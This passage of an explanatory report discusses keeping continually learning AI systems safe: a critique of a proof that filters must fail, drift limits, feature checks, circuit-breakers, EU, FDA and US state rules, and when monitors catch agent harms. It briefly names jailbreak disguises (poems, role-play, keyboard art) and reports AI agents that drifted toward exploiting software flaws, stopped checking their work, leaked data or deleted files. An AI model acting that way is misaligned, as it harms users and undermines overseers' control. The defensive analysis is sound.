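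The proof concerns a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and the program can verify a proof of it. Vassilev considers the statement

"every program that outputs x is longer than n",

where x is a prompt that the developer's policy forbids and n is a whole number. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since one can always make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.

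Suppose that, for some large n, the checker could verify the statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. Only the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write, changes the program's length, so if n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits. It would then output a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify the statement for any prompt when n is this large, even where it is true.

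The argument shows that every checker misses some truths about the lengths of programs. Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any policy doesn't follow from this, because a filter can recognise a harmful prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a very simple filter could perfectly enforce a policy that forbade every prompt containing the word "bomb", even though the theorem would apply to that filter too.

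The main theorem also assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. Vassilev offers a second theorem for real models, which accept only a limited amount of text, but its proof has an additional gap. In one of the proof's two cases, short programs can output all the forbidden prompts. The statement about program length is then false, so the checker hasn't missed a true statement.

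Vassilev also discusses a better reason to expect filters to fail. Nobody can define harm as precisely as "contains the word bomb", and people can disguise a request as a poem, a role-playing game or a picture made of keyboard characters. In Gray Swan's competitions, more than 1,000 participants got past models' safeguards.

The proof also doesn't show that updating works. If it did rule out every fixed set of safeguards, it would rule out each updated set as well. Vassilev writes only that adding rules against newly discovered attacks "may be effective". NIST's practical advice instead aims to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. It recommends that developers constantly search for new attacks, update their safeguards, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

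### Limits on how far a system can change

A developer can also restrict how a system changes after release. Companies already test updates before releasing them, as Cursor does, and keep earlier versions so they can go back to them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Both methods rely on separate versions that stay fixed while people use them.

Proposals for systems that learn continuously are less mature. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests requiring a system to stay within some measurable distance of the version that testers assessed. Drifting further would automatically trigger a new test.

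Because small daily changes add up, such a limit has to apply to the total change since the tested version, not the change since the previous update. If harmful compliance started at 0.3% and grew by 1% of its current value each day, as in the CodeBot example, a 20% limit on the total increase would trigger a test after 19 days. Enforcing this limit would still be expensive, because a tester would need about 70,000 prompts per version just to reduce the margin of error to the size of that increase.

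Barez also suggests keeping logs of what a system has learned from use, so that investigators could later work out why its behaviour changed. Another idea is to put safety behaviour in parts of the system that stay fixed, and let only the other parts learn. Chatbots with stored memory already have a crude version of this, because their notes change while their weights don't. However, the assistant that gradually stopped checking its work had fixed weights. Separating the parts of a single network is harder still, because the same weights hold both the model's safety training and its other skills.

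If researchers knew which internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features directly after each update. Barez argues that checking 50 features would take much less work than testing thousands of prompts, and might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods for finding these features were designed for fixed models, and researchers don't yet have mature ways to track them as a model learns.

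Test results could also come with an expiry date. Suppose long trials showed that harmful compliance never grew by more than 1% a day, and a regulator would accept a doubling. The result would then be valid for about 70 days. If the trials had missed a group of users whose copies changed faster, harmful compliance in those copies could more than double before the result expired.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose preventing a system from accumulating more experience than its developer can reliably forecast. They also propose "circuit-breakers" that pause or reverse learning when a monitor detects that the system is becoming unpredictable. These are directions for research, and Barez likewise says that none of the essay's main policy proposals is fully developed.

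### How the law treats a changing system

Many rules for AI are written as if a model doesn't change after release. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that some provisions of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The computing power used in training is a rough guide to what a model can do at release. If the model can gain abilities from use, both this measure and an audit before release become less reliable guides to what it can do later.

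The AI Act has a rule for systems that keep learning. A company that sells a high-risk system, such as one for screening job applicants, must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and must reassess it after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the company didn't plan for in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Changes don't count if the company determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation, even when the system makes them by learning from use. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

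The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The maker of an eye-disease classifier could use such a plan to retrain it for a new type of camera, if the new version passed the plan's tests.

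Both approaches depend on being able to describe the changes in advance. The maker of a classifier with one job can realistically say what will change and how accurate the result must be, but this is much harder for a general-purpose assistant. CodeBot's developer didn't intend it to get better at exploiting software flaws, so no plan would have included that change.

The main state laws on advanced AI focus more on what developers disclose. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

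When a company's models change every few hours, auditing the company has an advantage because an auditor can check whether it tests updates and responds to alarms. But Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning would weaken this kind of regulation too, since important changes could happen after a model leaves the developer's control.

Responsibility could also become unclear. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a developer takes effective steps to prevent a model from discriminating by race, and a software company adapts it for insurers. An insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate over a long period of use. The agent who caused the change may have had no way to notice it, and the developer who had the expertise no longer had control of the model. Regulators could require someone to monitor each user's copy, but that would mean watching what each user does with it,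 which would reduce users' privacy.

### Finding harm after it has begun

A monitor can stop a chatbot's reply before the user sees it, but with agents the alarm often comes too late. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents checks their actions afterwards, although the company hopes faster checks will eventually let it intervene before the agent acts. AISI's security team discovered the July incident because data was already leaving its systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that output filters may detect a learning system's new abilities or tendencies too late.

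A late alarm is still useful if the same failure would otherwise keep happening. Suppose a chatbot gives ten million replies a day and one in 100,000 is harmful. If the developer notices and fixes the problem after two days, about 200 harmful replies will have reached users, compared with 36,500 over a year. But a late alarm doesn't help much if a single failure does most of the damage. Restoring an earlier version of an agent won't undo a data leak, and it may not bring back files the agent deleted.

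A monitor has to check irreversible actions before the agent takes them. Checking every action beforehand would be disruptive. If an agent takes 200 steps in a session and the monitor wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless steps, about 18% of sessions will have at least one unnecessary interruption. If only five of those steps are irreversible and the monitor checks only those beforehand, the figure falls to 0.5%. This requires the developer to know which actions are irreversible, which is easier if the agent has only a few tools.

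Some harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, do not show up in any one output that a monitor could flag. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest borrowing from drug safety, where regulators collect reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale and look for patterns across many patients.
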